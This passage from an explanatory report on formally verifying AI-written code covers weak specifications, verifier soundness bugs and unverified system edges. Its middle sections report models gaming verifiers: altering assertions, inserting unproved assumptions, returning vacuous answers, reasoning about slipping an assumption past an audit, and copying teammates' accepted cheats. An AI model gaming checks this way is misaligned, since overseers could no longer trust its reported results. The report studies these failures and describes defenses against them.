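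On three earlier benchmarks, between 43% and 76% of the specifications passed this check. The failures are hard to interpret because Dafny also fails to prove some true statements.

In November 2026, *DafnyCert* added a way to prove that a specification is weak. Its definitions depend on the set of outputs that a specification allows for each valid input:

- **Strong**: valid inputs exist, and each has exactly one allowed output.
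- **Weak**: some valid input has more than one allowed output.
- **Vacuous**: there are no valid inputs.
- **Infeasible**: some valid input has no allowed output.

Under these definitions, a specification whose postcondition allows every output is normally weak rather than vacuous, and the overly strong sorting specification is infeasible. The definitions apply only to programs that always give the same output for the same input.

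The tool backs each verdict of "strong" or "weak" with a certificate that anyone can check again. A certificate of strength is a short method that calls the original one twice. In simplified form:

```
method Check(x1: Input, x2: Input) returns (y1: Output, y2: Output)
  requires Valid(x1) && x1 == x2
  ensures y1 == y2
{
  y1 := Original(x1);
  y2 := Original(x2);
}
```

When Dafny checks a call, it relies only on the called method's contract and ignores the code inside. Even though the same program runs twice on the same input, Dafny can therefore prove that the results are equal only if the contract allows a single output.

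A certificate of weakness is a second program that meets the same specification as the original, together with an input on which the two programs give different outputs. One method in the dataset calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, so Dafny accepts a second program that always returns 0. If the ladder has a single rung at height 463 and the largest allowed step is 1, the original program returns 462.

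The tool produced certificates for 3,570 of 3,910 methods without help. The researchers wrote four more by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the other 336 for about $90. A separate program checks each certificate using Dafny, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, as with proof-carrying code.

In all, 3,323 of the 3,910 specifications (85%) were weak. This percentage can't be generalized to all AI-written specifications, because most of the methods came from VeriEquivBench, where most of the verified specifications were known to be incomplete.

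The results are more informative about labels. VeriEquivBench had labeled 359 specifications strong in its single-method files, but 252 of them (70.2%) were weak. The labels recorded which step of the process had produced each specification, and nobody had checked its strength. In another benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, people had judged each specification individually and did much better, but 19 of the 185 they considered strong were weak. That is about one in ten, close to the share of faulty references that Feng and colleagues found in VERINA and CLEVER.

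### Freedom that somebody intended

A specification can allow several outputs on purpose. If [1] and [2] are the shortest lists in a collection, a correct contract for returning a shortest list accepts either. That contract is weak by the definition in *DafnyCert*, although nothing is wrong with it. Requiring the first of the shortest lists would make it strong, but the contract would then reject an equally good program that scans the collection from the other end.

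This kind of freedom is common. Of the 61 surviving changes that Goldweber and colleagues examined, 13 pointed to freedom that was intended. Pressure to remove it can introduce mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that two of their generated specifications added rules the task hadn't asked for, such as how to break a tie, so that only one answer would be allowed.

Properties of whole systems are almost always weak in this sense. The two that Certora proved about Balancer allowed the exchange to behave in many ways, most of them harmless. A verdict of "weak" would have been correct but wouldn't have drawn attention to the rounding.

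A certificate of weakness is more useful than the bare verdict because it includes a specific case for a person to judge. A person can easily see that a ladder with one rung at height 463 needs more rungs if no step may exceed 1. But the first case a tool finds may be harmless, such as the choice between [1] and [2]. To skip harmless cases, the person could ask for an accepted output that isn't a shortest list from the collection, but to write that request precisely they would have to write the missing clause.

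### Exact specifications of the wrong thing

None of these methods can directly check a specification against its intent. Examples and references capture some of that intent, because people chose them, but they can be incomplete or wrong. A proof that a specification allows only one output for each input doesn't show that the output is right. *DafnyCert* found a specification in Dafny-Synthesis that allowed exactly one output for every input, although people had labeled it weak. When the researchers read the task description, they saw that the specification described a different task.

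The same thing can happen when a model writes both the program and the specification. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a program and a specification that matched each other exactly for only 2.65% of the harder tasks. Many of these pairs solved a simpler problem than the one the user set. A search for weakness would also have missed most of AutoCedar's faulty plans, because they required access that the correct policy denies.

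A certificate of weakness doesn't show whether the model overlooked the missing clause or left it out to make the proof easier.

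## Passing the check without doing the task

Verifier gaming means getting an artifact accepted by changing the check, evading it or making it vacuous instead of doing the task. It can happen even when the verifier has no bugs and its verdict is correct for the statements it receives, because the model may have influenced those statements.

### Three routes

The contract for the Dafny search function requires the position of the first match. If a model writes a version that returns the last match, the verifier rejects it because it can't prove that no earlier item equals the value. The honest response is to fix the program.

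The model could instead change the specification. If it deletes the postcondition about earlier items, the faulty program passes. A stricter precondition can have the same effect, because the verifier then checks fewer inputs. If someone has kept the original specification, comparing the two versions reveals either edit.

A model can also leave the contract unchanged and assume what it was supposed to prove. Verification languages let an author state a fact without proof, which is useful for postponing a difficult step or describing code the verifier can't see. The verifier takes the fact as given and uses it to prove the rest. The contract is still correct, so a reviewer who looks only at the contract will miss the assumption.

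If the model writes both the specification and the program, it can pass the check by writing a specification that every program satisfies. There is no original specification to compare this one with, so somebody has to test the specification itself.

### How often models alter the problem

In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change a problem when nothing prevents it. They collected 630 C programs, each with at least one assertion to prove. The models had to return each program unchanged except for adding the annotations the verifier needs, such as loop invariants. The researchers then compared the structure of the returned code with the original and checked whether every original assertion was still there.

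Every model altered some of the programs. The share of altered outputs ranged across models from 8.7% to 63.0% on the 270 older programs, and from 17.8% to 72.8% on the 360 newer, harder ones. Measured success fell by about a fifth on average once the researchers stopped counting altered outputs as successes. For Llama 3.3 70B on the newer programs, first-attempt success fell from 3.56% to 0.25%, so nearly all of its accepted outputs had changed the problem. All the models were open, mostly from 2025, and they received no feedback from the verifier in this test.

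These figures count every change, including harmless ones. In one case, a model turned a variable into a macro, a name that the compiler replaces with fixed text. The change made no difference to the proof, and Xu and colleagues attribute it to coding habits from training.

They describe another case as cheating. The task was to prove that every item in an array is zero. The model rewrote the assertion so that item *i* had to be 1 if *i* divided by 65,536, rounded down, was greater than 250, and zero otherwise. The new assertion looks weaker but still requires every item to be zero, because the program allows fewer than 100,000 items, so the division gives 0 or 1 and the exception never applies.

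Rejecting that output was right, because the model had no permission to change the assertion, and nobody should have to do this arithmetic to find out whether a change matters. But the example is weak evidence that the model was trying to deceive the verifier.

### Mistakes, habits and choices

A model may alter a check by mistake, for example by copying it incorrectly or misunderstanding what it is allowed to edit. It may also do so out of a habit that training has reinforced, or deliberately, because it has worked out that the honest proof is failing and that interfering with the check would get the work accepted.

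The pattern of changes gives some evidence of whether they are copying errors. Copying errors should make proofs harder about as often as easier, and should also appear in tasks the model can solve honestly. If the changes nearly always remove the failing proof obligation, copying errors are a poor explanation.

We can identify a model's habits by looking at what its training rewarded. Tan trained a model by reinforcement learning on Dafny versions of programming problems. Its average score on validation tasks, which included partial credit for programs that compiled, rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan then read the logged answers to five of the tasks and found that they had shrunk to short, repeated templates. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0.

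That answer made no changes and added no assumptions. It passed because of a gap already in the specification, and it received the same reward as a real solution. Training can reinforce such answers even if the model never recognizes that the specification is weak. In another task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the required area, and the model called it. A user would be happy with that program, but the model learned little about how to write one.

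Tan responded by keeping only the tasks whose specifications a language model judged faithful, not too revealing and not trivial, which left 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a broader collection. The best average score on held-out tasks from this set was 24.7%, which suggests that much of the earlier 58.1% was due to the specifications. A later version of the training also penalized any answer that altered the specification or bypassed verification.

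Showing that a model deliberately chose to pass the check without doing the task requires further evidence. A researcher can compare its behavior on versions of the task that can and can't be solved honestly, or change only what the model is told about the check and see whether its behavior changes. The model's written reasoning also helps, although it may omit what led to the answer.

A proof that rests on an unapproved assumption is worthless whatever the reason for the assumption, so the reason doesn't affect whether to accept the artifact, but it does affect what to do next. A model that made a mistake can try again, whereas a habit or a deliberate choice casts doubt on its other work. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to exploit flaws in how training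 scored their work (reward hacking) went on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

### Scoring honest failure above dishonest success

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported a method for training models against a verifier. The method is meant to ensure that models don't score higher by gaming the verifier. The model writes a program and its proof over up to 20 turns, guided by the verifier's messages. Its score starts from the proof obligations it has met, so a nearly finished proof scores higher than a program that doesn't compile.

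Before each task begins, the training system counts the obligations in five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying within a list), loop invariants and termination. If a category *c* has *N* obligations and the verifier reports *e* failures, the model earns this fraction for the category:

*r*(*c*) = max(0, *N* − *e*) / *N*

The obligation ratio, Ω, is a weighted average of the fraction of obligations met in each category that the task uses. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5 each, and invariants and termination 0.25 each. If a program meets two of a task's three postconditions and one of its two safety obligations, and the task has no other obligations, then Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2) / 1.5, or about 0.61. The model can't raise Ω by adding easy obligations, because the counts are fixed in advance.

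An audit then looks for gaming. Its specification check extracts the contract from the submitted program and compares it with the original. Reformatting passes, but dropping, adding or changing a clause fails. Its proof check searches for constructs that tell the verifier to accept something unproved, and ignores any that the task's author put there. The full score is:

*s* = Ω − 1 × [audit failed] − 3 × [proof check failed] + 2 × [verified honestly]

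Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. The resulting order is:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Something assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

The partial proof in the example scores 0.61. The model would score at most 0 if it altered the contract until the verifier accepted the program, and at most −2 if it assumed the missing facts. The audit's result therefore overrides the verifier's, and an honest partial proof scores higher than a complete proof obtained by cheating.

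On DafnyBench programs with their code and proofs removed, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 66.1% of held-out tasks before training and 93.5% after training with partial credit. When it was trained with a pass-or-fail score and everything else the same, it solved 71.0%. The comparison shows the value of partial credit but not of the audit, because the pass-or-fail score also gave no reward for dishonest passes.

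The model's score also rose from 56.3% to 100% on *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a set of 500 tasks based on real bug reports in Python projects. The perfect score needs some caution because it may come from a smaller sample than the 109 held-out tasks the paper reports. No whole number of tasks out of 109 gives 56.3%, but 18 out of 32 does. In both tests, the researchers also chose the best version of the model by its score on the held-out tasks, which tends to inflate that score.

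### What the audit caught

Early in training on DafnyBench, the audit rejected 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on model size. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the rejection rate fell to near zero by the end of training. On SWE-Proof, the rate ended at 0.4% when the model wrote both the code and the proof.

The early rates overstate cheating, because the audit also rejects innocent edits. In one logged episode, the model had to add proof annotations without touching the code, but it rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop. The audit rejected this, and the proof also failed. Two attempts later, the model submitted an essentially empty program, which the verifier accepted because there was nothing left to prove. The audit brought the score to −0.6. Just before that submission, the model had described the invariant it needed in its reasoning, so the empty program looks like a slip. On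 the next attempt, it restored the original code, added the invariant and passed.

Another episode comes closer to a deliberate choice. The contract took two numbers, *x* and *y*, with *y* − *x* greater than 2, and required a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. No such number exists for 4 and 8, because 4 and 9 are consecutive squares. The model worked this out, then added an assumption that removed the difficulty. The verifier reported that every obligation was met, and the audit scored the submission at −3. In the next turn, the model ran out of space after 559 lines of reasoning, some of it about whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

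The model had recognized that the contract was impossible and looked for a way around it. It was open about this, explaining in a comment in its program why it was making the assumption. The training system gave it no way to report that the contract was impossible. A partial solution would still have scored better.

Ma and colleagues conclude that audit failures fell because the model stopped trying these routes once they were no longer rewarded. The model could also have found a route that the audit doesn't recognize, which wouldn't appear in the figures. The specification check is unlikely to miss such a route, because it compares the contract with a fixed original. The proof check relies on a list of known constructs, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it is only as good as its list for the language being checked.

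They audit the submitted program rather than the model's reasoning. Earlier research found that penalizing reasoning that reveals cheating teaches models to hide it.

### A proof about a model of the change

A valid proof can still be about the wrong program. Most software isn't written in a language that a verifier can handle directly, so someone has to build a formal model of the relevant part and prove properties of the model instead.

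Ma, Mikek and colleagues give an example from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In one reported bug, the axis of some histograms didn't stretch to fit the whole chart. The specification requires the smallest box that contains every point. The proved program is a Lean loop that widens a box as it goes through the points. The actual repair is a change to the library's Python code, which Lean can't read.

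To check that the Lean program matches the repaired library, the researchers translated it into Python and compared the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs. AI auditors also compared the proved program with the official repair step by step. This is good evidence that the two agree but, as the researchers say, it isn't a proof.

In the later training study, Ma and colleagues asked their model for both a patch to the real project and a proved program for Nagini, which verifies Python with added contracts. Nagini checked only the proved program, and hidden tests checked only the patch. A second model, trained specifically to write proofs, assisted. The system completed the proof in at most 88.1% of episodes, but at most 72.5% of its patches passed the tests.

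Those two peaks came from different stages of training. At the final stage, the system had a complete proof for 95 of the 109 issues and a working patch for 79, so at least 16 issues had a complete proof but a patch that failed. This can happen without any gaming if the model proves the right behavior in a short, self-contained program and then makes a mistake when it edits a large project.

Passing tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct either. Ma, Mikek and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 repair all 500 issues without a verifier, and 85.0% of its patches passed the hidden tests. AI auditors then looked for further tests that the official repair would pass and the model's patch would fail. They found such tests for nearly a third of the patches that had passed, which lowered the success rate to 58.2%. Some of the differences may not matter to users, since a bug report can often be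 resolved in more than one way.

### When the model writes its own specification

When the researchers supplied a correct specification, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved about 95% of the issues, as judged by the hidden tests. When the model had to write its own specification and prove its program against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verifier, which is no better than working without one.

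When the model's main task was to write specifications, AI auditors approved 56% of them. Few were empty, and in less than 4% of cases the auditors found that a buggy program could pass because a function's contract was too weak. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only some of the functions involved in the repair. A proof could then cover everything in the specification while the bug remained elsewhere in the code.

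This looks much more like limited understanding than gaming. Similarly, the vacuity check by Wang and colleagues flagged only 104 of 7,081 accepted contracts that models had written for Rust functions. But neither group trained its models on the verdict. If the reward depends only on verification, an empty specification gets the same reward as an exact one and is usually much easier to write. Yan and colleagues, who trained models to write Dafny specifications with rewards from the verifier, therefore measured specification quality separately.

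A simple defense for bug repairs is to require that the program from before the repair fail to verify, as each SWE-Proof task does. An empty specification would fail this check because it would accept both the old program and the new one. The check shows only that the specification excludes this particular bug, so the researchers also use mutation testing and require the verifier to reject most of the altered programs.

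### Defenses for Lean proofs

Gaming is easier to detect in Lean than in most languages because other programs can check a finished proof. People can keep the statement fixed, list the axioms and recheck the proof separately.

Fixing the statement means that the people responsible keep the theorem in a file the model can't edit. When a proof arrives, a tool checks that it proves exactly that theorem. The file must also include the definitions the theorem uses, because the same wording can mean something else under different definitions. For example, a theorem that a program's output is "sorted" guarantees little if the model supplied the definition of "sorted".

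Lean can reveal a theorem's assumptions by tracing it back through every lemma it uses and listing the axioms it depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms. If any lemma has `sorry` in place of a proof, that appears in the list too. Checking this list is more reliable than searching the text for suspicious words, because Lean derives the list from the proof itself.

Proofs about software often need extra axioms. In the Matplotlib example, the repaired code calls an existing function that selects points from a curve. The proof relies on an axiom that the function returns every point in order when it runs in a certain mode. An audit that allowed only the three standard axioms would reject this proof, so somebody has to approve a longer list of axioms for each project. Ma, Mikek and colleagues test each extra axiom by running the real function on many inputs. They also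 require the axiom to describe only code that the repair doesn't change, since an axiom about the new code could assume what the proof is meant to establish.

A Lean file can contain code that runs during compilation, so a malicious file could interfere with the program that is supposed to check it. A safer procedure exports the finished proof as plain data and passes it to a separate checker, which never runs the original file.

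Dafny and Verus allow the same comparison of specifications. But other tools can't recheck verdicts from Dafny and Verus, so detecting assumptions depends more on lists of forbidden constructs, like the one in the audit by Ma and colleagues.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Companies increasingly have many AI agents working on the same code, each able to see the others' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such groups, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

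When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Because nothing else changed, this drop is better evidence that the agents treated acceptance as permission than their own explanations are.

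Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. This is probably because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test, something no honest program in the record can show.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the following round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

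Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%, so starting new agents with a clean record removes most of the increase. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. The experiments used ordinary tests, so they don't show how often agents would game a formal verifier.

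There is less evidence from real use. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behavior that seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. It cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

These results are a reason not to let the agents that write the code edit the specifications. If an agent weakens a shared specification and the verifier accepts its work, the other agents see an accepted example to copy, and the verifier also checks their work against the weaker specification. If the specification is read-only, agents can still propose changes, but a person or a separate process has to approve them. The list of permitted axioms needs the same protection. Removing rejected cheats from the record that other agents read would also help.

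A read-only specification would not have prevented the cheating in these experiments, because the agents wrote code to fit the faulty test instead of editing it. Locking a faulty specification leaves honest agents unable to pass, as the impossible contract did in training. Agents need a way to report the fault to someone who can correct it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

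## Errors in the verifier, and in its picture of the running system

A verdict of "proved" can be wrong even if the model is honest and the specification is correct. The verifier may have a bug, or the running system may differ from the one it analyzed.

### The trusted base of one policy check

Suppose the company in the payment example asks whether anyone can issue a payment outside business hours. The verifier proves that nobody can, and the company puts the policy into service. For that proof to stop a payment at midnight, five things have to be correct:

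| Component | What it does | What an error would do |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Turns the policy's text into rules | The verifier checks a different policy from the one people read |
| Translation | Turns the rules into a formula | The proof is about the wrong formula |
| Solver | Searches for a counterexample | It misses a real counterexample or returns a false one |
| Enforcement engine | Decides live requests | It allows a request that the formula denies |
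| Data | Describes users, resources and circumstances | The engine makes the right decision for the wrong facts |

A false alarm is fairly easy to catch, because anyone can run the policy on the reported request and see whether the engine allows it. A false approval, in which the verifier accepts a policy that breaks the specification, is harder to notice because the verifier gives no request to test.

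### Two versions of Cedar

Cedar's developers reduce these risks by writing the core of the language twice. One version is a short, readable model in Lean. The other is the Rust code that applications run, which is faster and gives better error messages. In 2024 the model had 1,673 lines and the Rust code it covered had about 11,600, according to *How We Built Cedar*.

The developers proved properties of the model in Lean. For example, it denies a request whenever a forbid rule applies, and the order of the rules never matters. These proofs don't directly cover the Rust code, so a testing program generates millions of random policies, requests and sets of data and runs both the model and the Rust code on them. If the answers differ, at least one of the two is wrong. The tests run daily, for six hours on each part. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* adds that a new version of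 Cedar is released only if the model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date.

The first model was written in Dafny. Shah explains in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* that even minor updates to Dafny or its solver could make proofs time out. The Lean model also ran faster, taking about 4 microseconds per test instead of more than 3,300, so the daily tests could cover many more cases.

Each method found different bugs:

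| Method | Published | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 2024 | 4 | The validator never finished on some policies |
| Random comparison of Lean and Rust | 2024 | 10 | The two versions read some network addresses differently |
| Random tests of the Rust code alone | 2024 | 11 | The parser misread some text patterns |

Shah's earlier count for random testing was 25, not 21. The address bug shows how a small mismatch between the Rust code and the model could affect security. The code accepted octal (base 8) numbers in network addresses, and the model did not. Octal 010 means 8, so a rule for one network could apply to another.

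*How We Built Cedar* also lists nine bugs that random testing missed. In one, the Rust code wrongly implemented `in`, the operation that determines whether a user belongs to a group, and the tests never generated an input that exposed the mistake. Another is the validator that never finished, which the tests missed because the inputs that trigger the bug are very rare. Random testing also missed parser crashes on malformed policies, because the Lean model doesn't include a parser and the tests built only well-formed policies.

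Comparing two versions also can't reveal a mistake that both share. If the developers misunderstood how a feature should work and wrote it the same way twice, every test would pass. Proofs of simple properties, such as the priority of forbid rules, offer some protection.

### Proving the translation

When AWS published those figures, the Lean model did not yet cover the translation from Cedar into formulas. The developers had proved the translation correct on paper, but only for part of the language. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for all of Cedar.

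The main theorem is that a formula and its policy always give the same result. The proof compares two ways of reaching that result. For example, the translation turns the condition `context.inHours && resource.invoiceApproved` into H AND A. If the solver then sets H to true and A to false, the formula is false. If we instead put those values into the condition before translating it, we get `true && false`, which the translation simplifies to false, as Cedar would.

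Torlak proves that the two orders always give the same result and that the second always matches Cedar, so the first, which the verifier uses, matches Cedar too. An earlier attempt in Dafny to prove the theorem in one piece took about 8,000 lines for part of the language and was hard to maintain. The new approach requires small proofs for each operation, which later proofs can reuse.

SymCert must also turn the solver's answers into real counterexamples. The formula rules out circular groups only among the users and resources the policy can refer to, so the solver may return an answer in which an unrelated group contains itself. SymCert keeps the solver's values for everything that affects the policy and removes all other group memberships. Torlak proves that the result is a valid request, with valid data, that breaks the property.

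The proofs took 505 hours, compared with 111 hours to write the parts they cover. They revealed subtle bugs in the code that simplifies formulas and in the treatment of rules that fail to evaluate. Once the framework was in place, modeling and proving five kinds of analysis, including equivalence, took one working day.

Two parts of this analysis still have no proof. SymCert assumes that the solver is correct, and AWS runs a Rust version in production, which it compares with the Lean version in daily random tests. Zelkova, the older tool for Amazon's own policy language, has no machine-checked proof of its translation, although Torlak reports that it now runs a billion times a day. Torlak believes the same approach could work for Zelkova.

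### Deliberate approximations

Cedar's designers kept the language small enough to translate exactly. Verifiers for richer languages often simplify what they check, because the full behavior is too complicated to model or would take too long to check. A simplification can cause false alarms if it adds behavior that can't occur, or false approvals if it leaves out behavior that can.

| Simplification | Possible error |
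|---|---|
| Searching nested data only to a set depth | False approval |
| Following loops for only a set number of passes | False approval |
| Replacing rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic | False approval |
| Letting a calculation return any value near the true one | False alarm |
| Starting from contract states that no sequence of calls can produce | False alarm |
| Leaving out code that a payment can trigger | False approval |

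Google's verifier for the Common Expression Language uses a depth limit. If the limit is three and two rules differ only on lists nested four deep, the search will miss the difference. Google doesn't explain in its announcement whether the tool returns "Verified" or "Inconclusive" when the limit cuts a search short. If it returns "Verified", the result means only that there is no fault down to that depth.

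When a prover simplifies a contract's arithmetic, the type of error depends on the simplification. In the illustration of the Balancer theft, the pool should have charged for a value of 9.9 but rounded it down to 9. A prover that used exact arithmetic would calculate 9.9, find no loss and wrongly approve the contract. A prover that allowed any result within one unit of 9.9 would find the loss, because that range includes 9. But it would also reject a corrected contract that rounds up to 10, because it would still treat 9 as a possible result.

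Solidity verifiers make both kinds of mistake. The Certora Prover gave a false approval when it accepted the false claim about withdrawals from the small bank contract. Bartoletti and Lipparini report that SolCMC, which comes with the Solidity compiler, returned "unknown" on the same claim with one solver. With another solver, it correctly rejected the claim but gave no counterexample.

The Certora Prover can also raise false alarms by starting from states the contract could never reach. To exclude them, the user adds invariants that describe the reachable states. If the user assumes an invariant that is false, the prover skips some states that can occur and may approve a contract that violates its specification.

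### Soundness bugs in Lean and in solvers

Other errors are accidental, such as soundness bugs, which let a verifier accept something false. Lean protects against this with its kernel, a relatively small program that checks every proof, however complicated the tools that produced it. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel within a week.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these errors with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's July 22 release notes (2026), exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted authors, was not affected.

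The second bug was more serious because it affected comparator too. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on July 28. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

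The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the old version had an unrelated one, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had adapted the relevant official code.

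So a second checker helps only if it is up to date and independently written. Lean's notes on the fix recommend the latest version of nanoda to anyone who might receive malicious proofs. Lean's August notes confirm that some of the kernel bugs could get past comparator unless it also ran an external checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, after these fixes.

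A fault can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a library bug, found with GPT-5.6, that made a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear valid.

A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug. The risk is greater when an AI model has a reason to get its work accepted by any means, since current models can help find these bugs. Quick repairs limit the damage, but a company that relied on an affected version should recheck the important proofs that version accepted.

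SMT solvers are harder to protect because they are much larger than Lean's kernel. *Once4All* (2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas, and found 45 bugs in the solvers Z3 and cvc5, of which developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Some solver bugs don't threaten soundness. A crash, for example, only leaves the user without an answer.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5 that could invalidate proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Torlak tested SymCert with cvc5, but Cedar's formulas don't use finite field arithmetic, so this bug would not have affected them. Another advantage of a small policy language, then, is that its checks depend on less of the solver.

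Using several solvers improves soundness only if someone compares their answers. Zelkova takes the first answer from any of its three solvers, which saves time but doesn't catch wrong answers. For an important policy, a company could wait until two independent solvers agree.

### Verified systems with unverified edges

Bugs in the verifier may be less of a problem in practice than unverified code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three research prototypes that had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service consistent across several servers, and Chapar is a database spread over several servers.

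The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment lost stored data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A test in Chapar checked a condition that was always true |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

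The data loss happened in Verdi, which periodically saved a snapshot of its state. It deleted the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps left neither. Verdi also treated any failure to open the snapshot as proof that there wasn't one. If the operating system had too many files open, a restarted server could answer as if earlier operations had never happened. The proofs were based on the false assumption that the connecting code handled the disk correctly.

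Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, but found none. This is good evidence that verification worked where the developers had applied it, especially since unverified systems have many such bugs. The connecting code, specifications and supporting tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, so thorough testing was feasible. The researchers built tests that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

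The same pattern appears in lean-zip, a compression library written by ten AI agents. The agents proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing data under a gigabyte restores the original. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the library. The author removed the proofs, so that they wouldn't lead Claude to give up early, and had it test the code for about 19 hours.

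In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The theorem covered only data that the library had compressed itself, not archives from other sources, which can contain anything.

### A correct policy over false data

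In access control, the connecting code is the application that collects the facts, sends them to Cedar and acts on the answer. The payment policy depends on four facts. Personnel records show whether someone is a finance manager, a clock shows whether it is business hours, the invoice system records approvals, and the request's network address shows whether it came from the office. The verifier checks the policy for every combination of these facts, but it can't determine which combination is true at a given moment.

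Suppose a finance manager moves to the sales department and the personnel records are updated a week later. For that week, a salesperson can issue payments even though the policy, the proof and the engine all work as intended. A clock set to the wrong time zone would similarly allow payments at the wrong hours. Anyone who can edit the personnel records can grant payment rights without changing the policy, so an AI agent that updates those records needs limits as strict as those on an agent that writes policies.

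Missing data can be worse, because it can invalidate a proof that two policies are equivalent. One repair of the faulty payment policy kept its two permit rules and added a forbid rule for payments outside business hours, which made the policy equivalent to the correct one-rule version. Suppose a software update stops the application from sending the business-hours field, and a manager on the office network tries to issue a payment at midnight.

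In the one-rule policy, the rule reads the missing field and fails to evaluate. Cedar ignores the rule and denies the payment because no permit rule applies. In the three-rule policy, Cedar ignores the first permit rule and the forbid rule because both read the missing field. The second permit rule needs only the manager and network facts, so it applies and Cedar allows the payment.

The proof of equivalence was correct, but it covered only requests that fit the schema, and the schema requires the field. The application can prevent this failure by checking each request against the schema first. SymCert's proofs similarly assume that every user or resource mentioned in the policy, the request or the stored data has a record. Torlak notes that without this assumption, almost any interesting property could fail.

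Manual changes cause a different mismatch. During an outage, an engineer might loosen the live policy and forget to restore it. The company's files would still contain the proved version, and every check on them would pass. To catch this, the company has to retrieve the running policy and compare it with the proved one. A solver can do this, and if the live policy allows more, it returns a request that only the live policy allows. For cloud resources, `terraform plan` can reveal manual changes to anything in the state file, but not a server or firewall rule that someone created outside Terraform.

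Finally, some actions may never be checked against the policy. Cedar makes a decision only when an application requests one. If a nightly program issues payments by writing directly to the company's database, Cedar can't deny them. An AI agent with the database password could do the same. The company can prevent this by letting only the payment application write to the database and making that application request a decision from Cedar before every payment. A tool such as Zelkova can check the first condition if the database's access rules are in a language it supports. The second depends on the application's code, which a check of the policy doesn't cover.

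## What people must still review, and how far the pattern reaches beyond mathematics

Even with a sound verifier and accurate data, someone has to decide whether the specification is right. Proposals to replace code review with specification review depend on people being able to notice errors in a specification by reading it. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people can do this, and the results are mostly discouraging.

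### How well people read specifications

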